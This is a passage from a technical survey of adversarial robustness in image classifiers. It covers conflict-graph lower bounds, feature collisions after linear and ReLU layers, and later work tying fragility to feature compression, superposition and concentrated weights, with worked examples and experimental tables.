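A classifier that outputs probabilities can split them between the two classes. Let q_u be the lowest probability it gives to u's true class across all the pictures the attacker can make from u, and define q_v in the same way for v. At the colliding features, the probabilities of the two classes add up to 1, so q_u + q_v ≤ 1. Bhagoji and colleagues collect these constraints in a conflict graph, which has a point for each example and a line, or edge, between each conflicting pair.

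They also prove the converse, that some classifier achieves any set of values q between 0 and 1 that satisfies the constraint on every edge. For each feature vector z, this classifier gives the first class a probability equal to the largest q_u among the first-class examples that the attacker can move to z, and gives the second class the rest. If the attacker can also move a second-class example v to z, then v has an edge to each of those first-class examples, so the second class's probability is at least q_v. The graph therefore determines the lowest possible loss exactly, although training might not find a classifier that achieves it.

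The arrangement of the edges matters more than their number. Suppose there are four equally common examples. If one cat conflicts with three horses, the graph has three edges, but a classifier can get all the horses right by getting the cat wrong, for a robust accuracy of 75%. If two cats and two horses form two separate conflicting pairs, the graph has only two edges, but the classifier must get at least one example in each pair wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 50%.

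Cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, behaves similarly. With two separate pairs, the best choice is q = ½ for every example, which gives a loss of ln 2 (about 0.693), no better than answering "fifty-fifty" every time. With one cat against three horses, the best choice is q = ¼ for the cat and q = ¾ for each horse, which gives a loss of about 0.56.

The method builds on earlier work on classifiers that take the whole image as input. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculated the minimum loss under attack for two classes. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) extended this to cross-entropy, using a conflict graph in which two examples share an edge if the attacker can turn both into the same image.

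Considering only pairs of examples is not enough when there are more than two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) therefore uses a hypergraph, whose edges can join three or more examples. Suppose the attacker can make any two of three examples from different classes identical, but not all three at once. A classifier can then achieve q = ½ for each. If the attacker can turn all three into the same image, their values of q can sum to at most 1, so the best possible average falls to ⅓.

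### A linear layer: half of what survives

Without an extractor, the attacker makes u and v conflict by moving both to their midpoint, which takes a budget of half the distance between them. For a linear layer f(x) = Lx + k, Bhagoji and colleagues derive the smallest budget as follows.

1. A conflict requires changes δ and δ′ with L(u + δ) = L(v + δ′), which means L(δ − δ′) = L(v − u).
2. If δ and δ′ work, so do (δ − δ′)/2 and its negative, and neither is longer than the longer of the original two. The attacker can therefore always use equal and opposite changes.
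3. The condition becomes Lδ = L(v − u)/2. Its solutions are (v − u)/2 plus any kernel vector.
4. In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest solution has no kernel component.

The smallest budget that creates a conflict is therefore

ε* = ½ × the length of the part of v − u perpendicular to the kernel

The matrix that drops the third coordinate is again an example, with u = (0, 0, 0) and v = (3, 0, 4). The pictures are 5 apart, so without the layer a conflict requires a budget of 2.5. The layer preserves only the (3, 0, 0) part of their difference, which lowers the required budget to 1.5. The attacker moves u to (1.5, 0, 0) and v to (1.5, 0, 4), and both then have the features (1.5, 0).

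The table compares this case with the two extremes. The layer, its kernel and the distance between the pictures are the same in every row.

| v, with u = (0, 0, 0) | Difference between the classes | Limit without the layer | Limit with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | wholly outside the kernel | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (3, 0, 4) | partly inside | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 5) | wholly inside | 2.5 | 0 |

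In the last row, the two pictures collide without any attack. The nullity is 1 in every row, so the nullity alone doesn't determine the limit.

For other norms, step 4 changes. The attacker adds the kernel vector that makes the norm of v − u smallest, and the limit is half that smallest norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) has the kernel vector (1, −1, 0). If u = (0, 0, 0) and v = (4, 0, 0), the ℓ∞ limit without the layer is 2. Adding (−2, 2, 0), a multiple of that kernel vector, changes the difference to (2, 2, 0), so the limit with the layer is 1.

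Even a very large kernel can be harmless. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a "big MNIST" that replaces each pixel with a block of identical pixels. With 2 by 2 blocks, a picture has 3,136 numbers. If the first layer averages each block, it outputs 784 numbers and has a nullity of 2,352. That is three quarters of the input dimensions, the same share as in DeiT-Tiny's first layer. But any two of these pictures differ by a pattern that is constant within each block and therefore perpendicular to the kernel, so every ℓ2 limit stays the same.

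The averaging layer could even help, because it removes any part of an attack that varies within a block. Shafahi and colleagues found that classifiers trained in the ordinary way are much more vulnerable on big MNIST than on the original. They also proved that the best achievable robustness is the same for both if the attack budget grows in proportion to the length of the pictures.

*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) decomposes an attack into a part in the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. Bhagoji and colleagues instead decompose the difference between two images from different classes, which links the kernel to robust accuracy.

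For a linear layer, the limit also depends only on the features of the two pictures, but this fails for nonlinear extractors. One example from Bhagoji and colleagues is an extractor that returns only the angle of a point in the plane, as seen from the origin. The points (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) have features of 0 and 90 degrees, and so do (10, 0) and (0, 10). To move both points of a pair to 45 degrees, the attacker needs a budget of about 0.07 for the first pair and 7.07 for the second. The distance between two pictures in feature space therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to make them conflict.

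### Searching for conflicts behind ReLU

ReLU can reduce the limit even when the weight matrix has no kernel. In an example from Bhagoji and colleagues, the extractor applies ReLU to each coordinate of two pictures, u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). The pictures are about 12.04 apart, so the limit without ReLU is half that, about 6.02. With ReLU, the attacker can move u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5). Each change has length 5, and the changed pictures both have the features (4, 0).

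To find such collisions in a trained network, Bhagoji and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Each on-off pattern defines a region with flat boundaries, and finding the collision that needs the smallest budget within one region is a convex problem that a standard solver can solve exactly. The algorithm starts from the midpoint of u and v, where a collision exists because the two changed pictures are identical, and solves the convex problem for the on-off pattern at that point. If a unit's input is exactly zero for both changed pictures, and the solver's output indicates that switching the unit would reduce the budget, the algorithm switches it and solves the problem for the neighbouring region. It stops when no such switch would reduce the budget further.

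In the example, the midpoint is (5, −0.5), where the first unit is on and the second is off. Solving this region's problem gives the correct answer, 5.

If v is changed to (9, −3), the search returns a larger budget than necessary. The midpoint is now (5, 0.5), so both units are on. In this region, two pictures collide only if they are identical, and the midpoint is the best choice, with a budget of 5.32. No unit is at zero, so the algorithm stops. But moving u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −3) would have required a budget of only 5.

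The algorithm can therefore overestimate the budget that a conflict requires and leave edges out of the graph. The resulting lower bound on the loss is still valid, because adding the missing edges could only raise it. The search always ends because it never returns to a region, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, and there is no proof that the search ends quickly.

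Bhagoji and colleagues also adapted Auto-PGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, to search for collisions at a fixed budget, but it was far less effective than their own algorithm. They don't explain why, but an ordinary attack can end anywhere in a region of mislabelled pictures, whereas a collision after a layer of 300 units requires up to 300 exact equalities at once. An attack that takes small steps tends to end near such a point, not on it. ReLU's gradient is also zero for inactive units, so it doesn't indicate which of them to switch on.

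### The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments

Bhagoji and colleagues tested small networks on two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures the same size as MNIST's. Their main network turns 784 pixels into 300 units, then 200, then two outputs, with ReLU after the first two layers. They computed the lowest possible cross-entropy after each linear step and each ReLU, for ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 6. The examples in the graph were training pictures.

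They compared these bounds with the input-space bound, which applies to every classifier. In their 2021 work, Bhagoji and colleagues computed that bound for 5,000 training pictures per class from classes 3 and 7 of each dataset. On MNIST, it stays at zero up to a budget of about 3.0, so even the closest 3 and 7 are about 6 apart. On Fashion-MNIST, where classes 3 and 7 are dresses and sneakers, it is 0.401 at a budget of 5.0. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 0.451 on the same training pictures, and a ResNet-101 about 0.42, so the best networks come close to the bound at that large budget.

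In the 2023 experiments, the first linear layer, whose shape forces a nullity of 484, already raised the bound above the input-space bound in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The first ReLU raised it considerably further. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute this to sparse features, which allow more collisions, as Li and colleagues argued. The second linear layer, from 300 units to 200, added little. The second ReLU had a measurable effect, mainly in the ordinary network. The bounds on classification error showed the same pattern.

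The training method also affected robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that trains the network to give similar outputs for a picture and its altered version. The training budgets were 1, 2 and 3 on MNIST, and 2 and 3 on Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary training gave the least robust linear layers. Larger training budgets generally gave more robust ones, with diminishing returns, though some layers were less robust with a larger budget than with a smaller one. The first layer was somewhat less robust with TRADES than with adversarial training, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the second ReLU.

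All these networks have the same shape, so their first layers have the same forced nullity. But the first layer reduces robustness more in some than in others, as one would expect if training changes which directions the kernel contains.

Halving the width of the layers made the features less robust, and halving it again reduced their robustness further. This is evidence against Ozbulak and colleagues' recommendation of compact networks. The narrower first layers have larger kernels, and here larger kernels went with lower robustness. The matrices came from separate training runs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a kernel's size from that of its position, but fewer outputs give training fewer dimensions in which to preserve the differences between classes.

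Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid reducing the features' effective dimension below that of the input. Doing so would remove one source of conflicts, but the big MNIST example shows that it isn't always necessary. Designers also can't follow this advice through the whole network, since a classifier has to end with a few outputs.

The measured bounds are probably too low, because the search misses some edges and the graph contains only a sample of the possible pictures. Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2021 that the input-space bound rises as the sample grows, because a larger sample contains more close pairs. On artificial data, the gap between the sample's bound and the true bound also widened with the dimension of the data.

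The method hasn't been applied to the networks people use in practice. It can handle shortcut connections but not attention, so it doesn't cover vision transformers. Bhagoji and colleagues say the search would have to become considerably faster to work on the deep networks used on ImageNet.

### Layers without collisions

The 2023 experiments also included a small convolutional network, whose first linear layer didn't raise the bound. The layer's 20 filters turn 784 pixels into more than 11,000 numbers if they move one pixel at a time, so its shape doesn't force collisions. If a layer is injective, the changed pictures have the same features only if they are identical, so the bound stays at its input-space value.

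Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, criticize the method for rating every injective extractor as perfectly robust. It does so because a later layer could in principle undo any distortion. The method therefore attributes all of a network's vulnerability to the layers that reduce the dimension. In convolutional networks, the intermediate layers usually output far more numbers than the picture contains, so the method gives no information about them.

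A collision can appear at one layer even though an earlier layer causes most of the drop in the limit. Suppose the first layer of a network turns (a, b) into (100a, b), and the second adds the two numbers. Let u = (0, 0) and v = (0, 4), so that the classes differ only in b. The limit is 2 for the input and still 2 after the first layer, which is injective. After the second layer it drops to about 0.02, because an attacker can imitate a change of 4 in b by changing a by 0.04. If the first layer had left a unchanged, adding the two numbers would have reduced the limit only to 1.41, so most of the drop comes from the first layer's scaling of an irrelevant coordinate.

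Wang and Cullina address this by adding a random linear projection to fewer dimensions after the extractor and measuring the conflicts after the projection. In the example, projecting the first layer's output to a single random combination typically gives a limit of about 0.02, compared with between 1 and 2 when the same projection is applied directly to the input. The test now detects the distortion in the first layer, even though that layer has no collisions.

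Another option is to restrict the classifier on top. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* considers only linear classifiers and proves that the robustness of the features constrains the robustness of the classifier, however the features were trained. A linear classifier cannot undo an arbitrary distortion, so even an injective extractor can limit its robustness. The restriction is realistic when someone reuses a large network's features and trains only a new final layer.

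### Limits that apply to every classifier

A feature extractor can lower the maximum robust accuracy but not raise it, because a classifier built on the extractor is still an image classifier. If the maximum for all image classifiers were already low, feature collisions would explain little of the lack of robustness. Shafahi and colleagues investigated when such a limit must exist.

Their main theorem treats pictures as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume. The pictures with other labels then fill at least half, and in a high-dimensional cube nearly every point is close to any set that large. The pictures more than ε away from it, in ℓ2 distance, fill at most

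exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

of the cube. For ε = 1 this is about 0.03%, while the diagonal of the cube for a 224-by-224 colour picture is 388 long. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, the classifier would therefore mislabel at least 99.97% of its pictures either immediately or after a change of length 1.

Real classes are not spread evenly, so the theorem multiplies the 0.03% by U, the highest density of the class relative to an even spread. It therefore guarantees nothing once U exceeds about 3,400. If the pictures in a class avoid the top 1% of every pixel's range, U is at least 10⁶⁵⁷. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be uninformative for highly concentrated classes. They say the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the budget and the norm.

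Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and the enlarged MNIST images have 3,136, but CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They take this as a sign that the highest achievable robustness is lower on CIFAR-10.

Direct measurements don't support a low ceiling on robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets ε. Two pictures can conflict in input space only if they are at most 2ε apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures of different classes in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They used four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

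| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a few faulty pictures, such as duplicates with different labels. Every remaining distance exceeds 2ε. This would still hold for Restricted ImageNet at the more common budget of 4/255, where 2ε is 0.031. It fails for MNIST at 0.4, the largest budget Tramèr and colleagues used, because 2ε is then 0.8 and the smallest distance is 0.737.

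Yang and colleagues also prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to r. After such a change, a picture is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so its label stays the same, except possibly when both distances are exactly r.

The ℓ2 figures from Bhagoji and colleagues in 2021 agree. For classes 3 and 7 of CIFAR-10, cats and horses, the input-space bound stays at zero up to a budget of about 4.0, eight times the usual 0.5, so the closest cat and horse are about 8 apart. To make even these two conflict at the usual budget, a linear layer would have to reduce their difference to a length of 1, discarding more than 98% of its squared length. A kernel that covers most of the input dimensions could do this, but only if it contained nearly all of the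 difference between the two images.

Both measurements use finite datasets, so the full classes may lie closer together than measured. Yang and colleagues reply that closer pairs must be rare, since the test sets contained none.

Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a family of artificial tasks. In each task, some robust features determine the label through a rule that varies from task to task. The sign of one other coordinate also matches the label, but an attacker can flip it. A learner can use that coordinate to reach 100% clean accuracy, and each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. But every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the tasks, because the training examples contain too little information about the rule.

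In practice, adversarially trained networks are also much more robust on training pictures than on test pictures. A network that Yang and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 withstood a ten-step attack on 93.45% of its training pictures but only 43.51% of its test pictures. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, narrowed the gap but did not close it. For one version of TRADES, an adversarial training method, dropout raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and lowered robust training accuracy from 91.23% to 78.81%.

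These figures also limit how many errors conflicts can explain. If a network withstands every allowed attack on 93% of its training pictures, conflicts among those pictures, at any layer, can account for errors on at most the other 7%. A stronger attack would find more errors and raise this limit somewhat. But test pictures may conflict even if the extractor keeps the training pictures apart, and a graph built from training pictures alone, like the one in the 2023 experiments, would not show this.

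## 2024–2026: fragility is traced to compressed features

A layer can make a network fragile without losing any information, for example by multiplying an irrelevant coordinate by 100. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups proposed explanations of adversarial examples that don't depend on exact collisions. All of them involve compression, but the term refers to several different effects.

### A fragile network without collisions

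Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, compare a network with the best possible classifier for the same task. The work first appeared as a preprint in 2024. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- There are d training points, and each is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
- Each point has its own label, so there are also d classes.
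- The network's output for class i is exactly 1 at point i and exactly 0 at every other training point.

The best classifier here picks the nearest training point. When the dimension d is large, random points are, with high probability, at least about √(2d) apart. This classifier therefore withstands any change up to about half that distance, which is 70.7 for d = 10,000. But the network's label flips after a change whose size doesn't grow with d.

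The proof treats the network as linear, so all its layers together amount to one matrix W.

1. Let the training points be the columns of a matrix X. The third assumption then says that WX is the identity matrix, so W is the inverse of X.
2. The QR decomposition writes X as QR. The columns q₁, …, q_d of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The last point is the only one with a component along q_d.
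3. The output for class d must be 0 at all the other points, so it can depend only on q_d. It equals (q_d · x)/R_dd, where R_dd is the length of the last point's component along q_d.
4. For random points, R_dd is the absolute value of a single normal draw, so it is usually below 1. The whole point has a length of about √d, or 100.
5. The attacker removes this small component and adjusts the one along q_{d−1}. The output for class d falls from 1 to 0, and the output for class d − 1 rises from 0 to 1.

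The squared length of this change averages 4 for any d, so a typical attack has a length of about 2. Any point can be placed last in the matrix, so the argument applies to every class.

Two points in the plane show the same effect. Let (10, 0) belong to class 1 and (30, 1) to class 2. The only matrix that gives the required outputs has rows (0.1, −3) and (0, 1). The points are 20 apart, so the nearest-point classifier withstands a change of 10. But lowering the second coordinate of (30, 1) by 0.25 makes both outputs 0.75, and any further reduction changes the label to class 1.

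This matrix and the theorem's W are both invertible. No two inputs collide at any layer of the network, and its features would show no conflict under the 2023 condition. Gao and colleagues instead use "feature compression" to mean that the output for a class depends on one direction out of 10,000, although the classes differ in nearly all of them.

The network has approximate collisions. For d = 10,000, the inverse of a random matrix typically stretches one direction by a factor of about 180 and shrinks another to about 1/200 of its length. An attacker benefits from the stretched directions.

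### How much depends on the assumptions

The requirement of exact outputs matters most. Gao and colleagues justify it on the grounds that an accurate classifier needs its largest output at the right class, and that exact values simplify the analysis. But a slightly looser requirement allows a very different network, also linear, whose output for class i is (xᵢ · x)/d. For d = 10,000, the correct output is close to 1 and the others typically lie within 0.04 of 0. This network classifies every training point correctly and withstands a change of nearly 70, almost as much as the nearest-point classifier. The theorem therefore shows that fitting the zeros exactly reduces robustness, but not that networks must be fragile.

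The number of points also matters. With 5,000 points in 10,000 dimensions, each point has a large component perpendicular to all the others. The smallest matrix that produces exact outputs then withstands a change of about 50.

Theorem 6 drops the assumption of one label per point. It uses 2^d points x = Az, where A is a random matrix, every entry of z is +1 or −1, and the last entry of z is the label. The distance between the two classes again grows as √d. If the network's outputs are exactly +1 and −1, they can depend only on a single direction, and a change of constant size in the input reverses them.

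Gao and colleagues tested this case with d = 12, which gives 4,096 points. They also multiplied every column of A except the last by five, which leaves the predicted attack size unchanged but makes it harder for a network to use other directions without errors. Of 50 trained linear networks, 20 classified all the training points correctly, and 18 of these had roughly the weights that the theorem assumes. In those 18, the attack had to be on average 36% as long as A's last column, compared with a predicted 33%. In an earlier batch of ten accurate networks, nine came close to the prediction, but the tenth required an attack of 78%, compared with a predicted 7%, so perfect accuracy evidently doesn't force a network into the fragile solution.

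### From linear networks to photographs

For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues use the gradient of each class score, which is the direction in pixel space that raises the score fastest. Their Theorem 7 concerns two nearby points, one shifted slightly towards class 1 and the other towards class 2. To give the first point the same two scores as the second, an attacker needs to add only the part of the difference between the points that lies in the plane of the two gradients.

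If the gradients pointed in random directions, this part would have only about 0.4% of the full length for a picture with 150,528 numbers. But the network's scores would then have nothing to do with how the classes differ, and this is most of what the theory has to explain.

The theorem applies only near a single point. To cover longer distances, Gao and colleagues compare two routes that start at the same picture and produce the same change in scores. The first goes straight to a picture of the other class, and the second follows the gradient, as an attacker would. If the gradient has roughly the same length everywhere, the attacker's route is cos θ times as long as the straight one, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the straight route.

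A small cosine isn't necessarily a defect. Two photographs of different dogs differ mostly in background, pose and lighting. These wouldn't affect a perfect classifier's output, so its gradient would also be nearly perpendicular to the difference between the photographs.

In ReLU networks trained on artificial data with d = 17, the attacks were about 15% as long as half the difference between the classes, and the cosine was also about 0.15. The tests on real pictures were very small. For MNIST, Gao and colleagues erased part of the upper-left stroke in each of five images of a 7 until the network classified it as a 1. For ImageNet, they tested Inception-ResNet-v2, a large convolutional classifier, on four photographs of English springers, each paired with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. The table gives attack lengths as a share of half the distance between the two pictures, which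 Gao and colleagues treat as the limit for an optimal classifier.

| Picture | Predicted attack | Attack found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | 28% | 25% |
| MNIST 2 | 61% | 69% |
| MNIST 3 | 56% | 57% |
| MNIST 4 | 35% | 82% |
| MNIST 5 | 80% | 81% |
| ImageNet 1 | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet 2 | 3.5% | 8.3% |
| ImageNet 3 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| ImageNet 4 | 8.1% | 6.8% |

The predictions use gradients measured along the whole straight route, and most are fairly accurate. The cosine alone is a much worse predictor. On ImageNet it averaged only a few thousandths, which would imply attacks of less than 1% if the gradient stayed the same length. The gradients along the route must therefore have been many times longer than at the starting picture, so the simple explanation in terms of angles fails on the photographs.

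Half the distance between two photographs is also a doubtful limit for an optimal classifier. In the example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of length 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, whereas the half-distance limit for the four springers was between 80 and 99. The ImageNet network is certainly fragile, but these percentages exaggerate how far it falls short of an optimal classifier.

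### Three features in two dimensions

In work on superposition, a "feature" is a property of the input, such as "has wheels", that a network represents as a direction in its activations. A layer with m activations can hold only m perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then partly activates others, which is called interference. Interference usually does little harm if only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once.

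Suppose three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ measure the evidence for three classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A network has to store this evidence in two numbers. It assigns each class i a direction vᵢ in the plane, computes h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃, and uses vᵢ · h as the score for class i.

If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the score for class i is 1.5xᵢ − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). The subtracted term is the same for all three classes, so the class with the most evidence always gets the highest score, and the network has no adversarial examples despite its superposition.

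Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an example with a different arrangement: v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, −1)/√2. The third direction points partly towards the first and partly away from the second. The evidence (0.5, 0.6, 0) gives scores of 0.5, 0.6 and −0.07, so the network correctly predicts class 2. Raising the evidence for class 3, x₃, to 0.1 changes the scores to 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03, so the network now predicts class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

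Both arrangements turn three numbers into two and have a nullity of 1. The kernel of the first consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). Adding one of these changes all three numbers by the same amount, so it never changes which is largest, and therefore never changes the true class. The kernel of the second consists of the multiples of (−1, 1, √2), and adding one of these can change the true class.

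### Superposition in toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on a similar task with k classes and m dimensions, in work first released in 2025 under a different title. They counted an attack as successful only if the true class stayed the same. When m equaled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

They then raised the number of classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

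| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Attacks within the same budget succeed far more often once the directions must overlap. More classes also make the task harder, but the comparison still supports a causal role for superposition in these networks.

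Stevinson and colleagues also derived the best ℓ2 attack from the directions and compared it with the attacks that a standard algorithm found. The cosine between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, with or without superposition, and the algorithm follows the same gradient.

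Attacks often work on networks other than the one they were made for, and the geometry of the features may explain why. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their feature directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations led to nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

An independent reproduction in 2026 confirmed the main trends. In two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 100% with one class per dimension to 18.7% with four. Some figures differed noticeably from the originals because the reproduction trained the networks for longer and used a stronger attack. It also found that correlated features can merge into a shared direction when dimensions are limited, whereas Stevinson and colleagues expected them to move apart.

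Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer, the network generally became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs with opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

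### Superposition in image classifiers

In real networks, nobody knows the full list of features, so researchers can't measure superposition directly. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, with a narrow layer of m numbers inserted just before the last layer.

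The experiments tested whether overlaps between class directions predict the side effects of an attack. For instance, an attack that turns "truck" into "car" may also raise the score for "ship" and lower the one for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with m = 2 and 0.16 with m = 10. The correlation should be high at m = 2 because all ten scores then depend on only two numbers. The same trend appeared in ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, and in transformers without a narrow layer when strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective dimension of their features.

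These correlations describe only what attacks look like. Stevinson and colleagues separately report how often attacks succeed on CIFAR-10 with a small ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions before the last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

They use this result to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures falls along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack hardly changes. But the figures are also evidence against superposition at the last layer as a main cause. Ten classes fit into ten dimensions without overlap, yet the attack still defeats the network on most pictures. Removing the bottleneck raises accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. Superposition in earlier layers might still matter, but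 this experiment didn't vary it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis studied earlier layers of ResNet-18 with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The approximation was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. It might also mean that these networks respond to less fine detail in a picture and so have fewer features to represent. A strong attack raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the vulnerability superposition causes without a way to change it in real networks.

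### The objection from narrow networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks and found that, for the same amount of computation, deep and narrow ones were more robust than wide and shallow ones. If superposition makes networks fragile, the opposite should arguably be true, since narrow networks have to fit their features into fewer dimensions. Replacing the usual blocks with bottleneck blocks, which narrow the features inside each branch, also improved robustness. In a large network, this raised accuracy against a 20-step attack from 56.78% to 57.49% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.76% to 32.08% on CIFAR-100. Similarly, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that reducing the width or depth of the later layers improves robustness,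 up to a limit.

One reply is that width doesn't determine superposition. A deep, narrow network can spread its features over more layers, so each layer may have fewer to represent. Two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of units may have similar superposition. The objector can answer that a narrower layer must still pack information more densely to pass on the same amount.

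Neither side can settle this without measuring superposition. The comparison also changes depth and width together, and even the narrow networks are fairly wide. The comparison still counts against a simple rule that fewer dimensions mean less robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues found this pattern, but in small, fully connected networks with no connections that bypass a narrow layer.

### Weights concentrated in a few directions

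Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, study compression in the engineering sense. A weight matrix is compressible if a few of its rows or singular values account for most of its magnitude, so engineers can delete the rest with little loss of accuracy. They hypothesize that this concentration creates a few highly sensitive directions.

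Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and the squares of its singular values add up to 100. If all the singular values are equal, each is 1, and the layer doesn't enlarge any change to its input. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5, and an attacker can use those four directions to make a change five times as large. The layer now also has a nullity of 96, but that isn't what causes the damage, because setting 96 of the original values to zero and leaving the other four at 1 would produce the same kernel without enlarging any change.

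For singular values, their bound is

largest singular value ≤ [(1 − s)/(1 − β)] × (√h / k) × ‖W‖_F

Here h is the width of the layer, k is the number of dominant singular values, and s is the share of the total outside those k. The spread β is zero if the dominant values are equal, and ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which is 10 in the example. The bound is exact when all 100 values are equal. With four values it allows up to 25, but the true figure is 5.

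Barsbey and colleagues combine the bounds for all layers into a limit on how much an attack can raise the loss. A low limit guarantees some robustness, but a high one doesn't prove that a network is fragile, so the evidence for a link to fragility is mainly experimental. In a small network with two hidden layers, the correlation between the limit and the measured increase in loss was 0.947.

Barsbey and colleagues tested the hypothesis by changing compressibility directly. They first trained a network with 400 hidden units on MNIST, adding a penalty that favours a few large singular values. They held ‖W‖_F fixed so only the distribution of the singular values could change. As the weights became more concentrated, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and caused larger changes in the features, as the hypothesis predicts.

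Robust accuracy also fell in fully connected networks and in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whether the concentration was in rows or in singular values. For ResNet-18, Barsbey and colleagues used ordinary weight decay, so the effect doesn't depend on holding the size of the weights fixed. Concentration in rows also reduced robust accuracy in a vision transformer and in CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Adversarial training raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks were still less robust.

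Another test separated the effect of concentrating the weights from the effect of enlarging them. Enlarging all the weights made a network more vulnerable to attacks designed for individual pictures. Concentrating them also made it vulnerable to universal attacks, in which a single pattern fools the network on many pictures. This fits the idea that all inputs share a few sensitive directions.

Earlier studies disagree about whether compression helps or hurts robustness, and Barsbey and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A common penalty used to remove rows also shrinks the weights overall, which helps robustness. In their tests, the harm from concentration eventually outweighed this benefit. Training low-rank networks as a defence therefore also requires limiting the largest singular values.

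### Three claims about reduced representations

A network may lose directions, base its decisions on only a few directions, or let several features share directions. These can occur separately, and each can be harmless.

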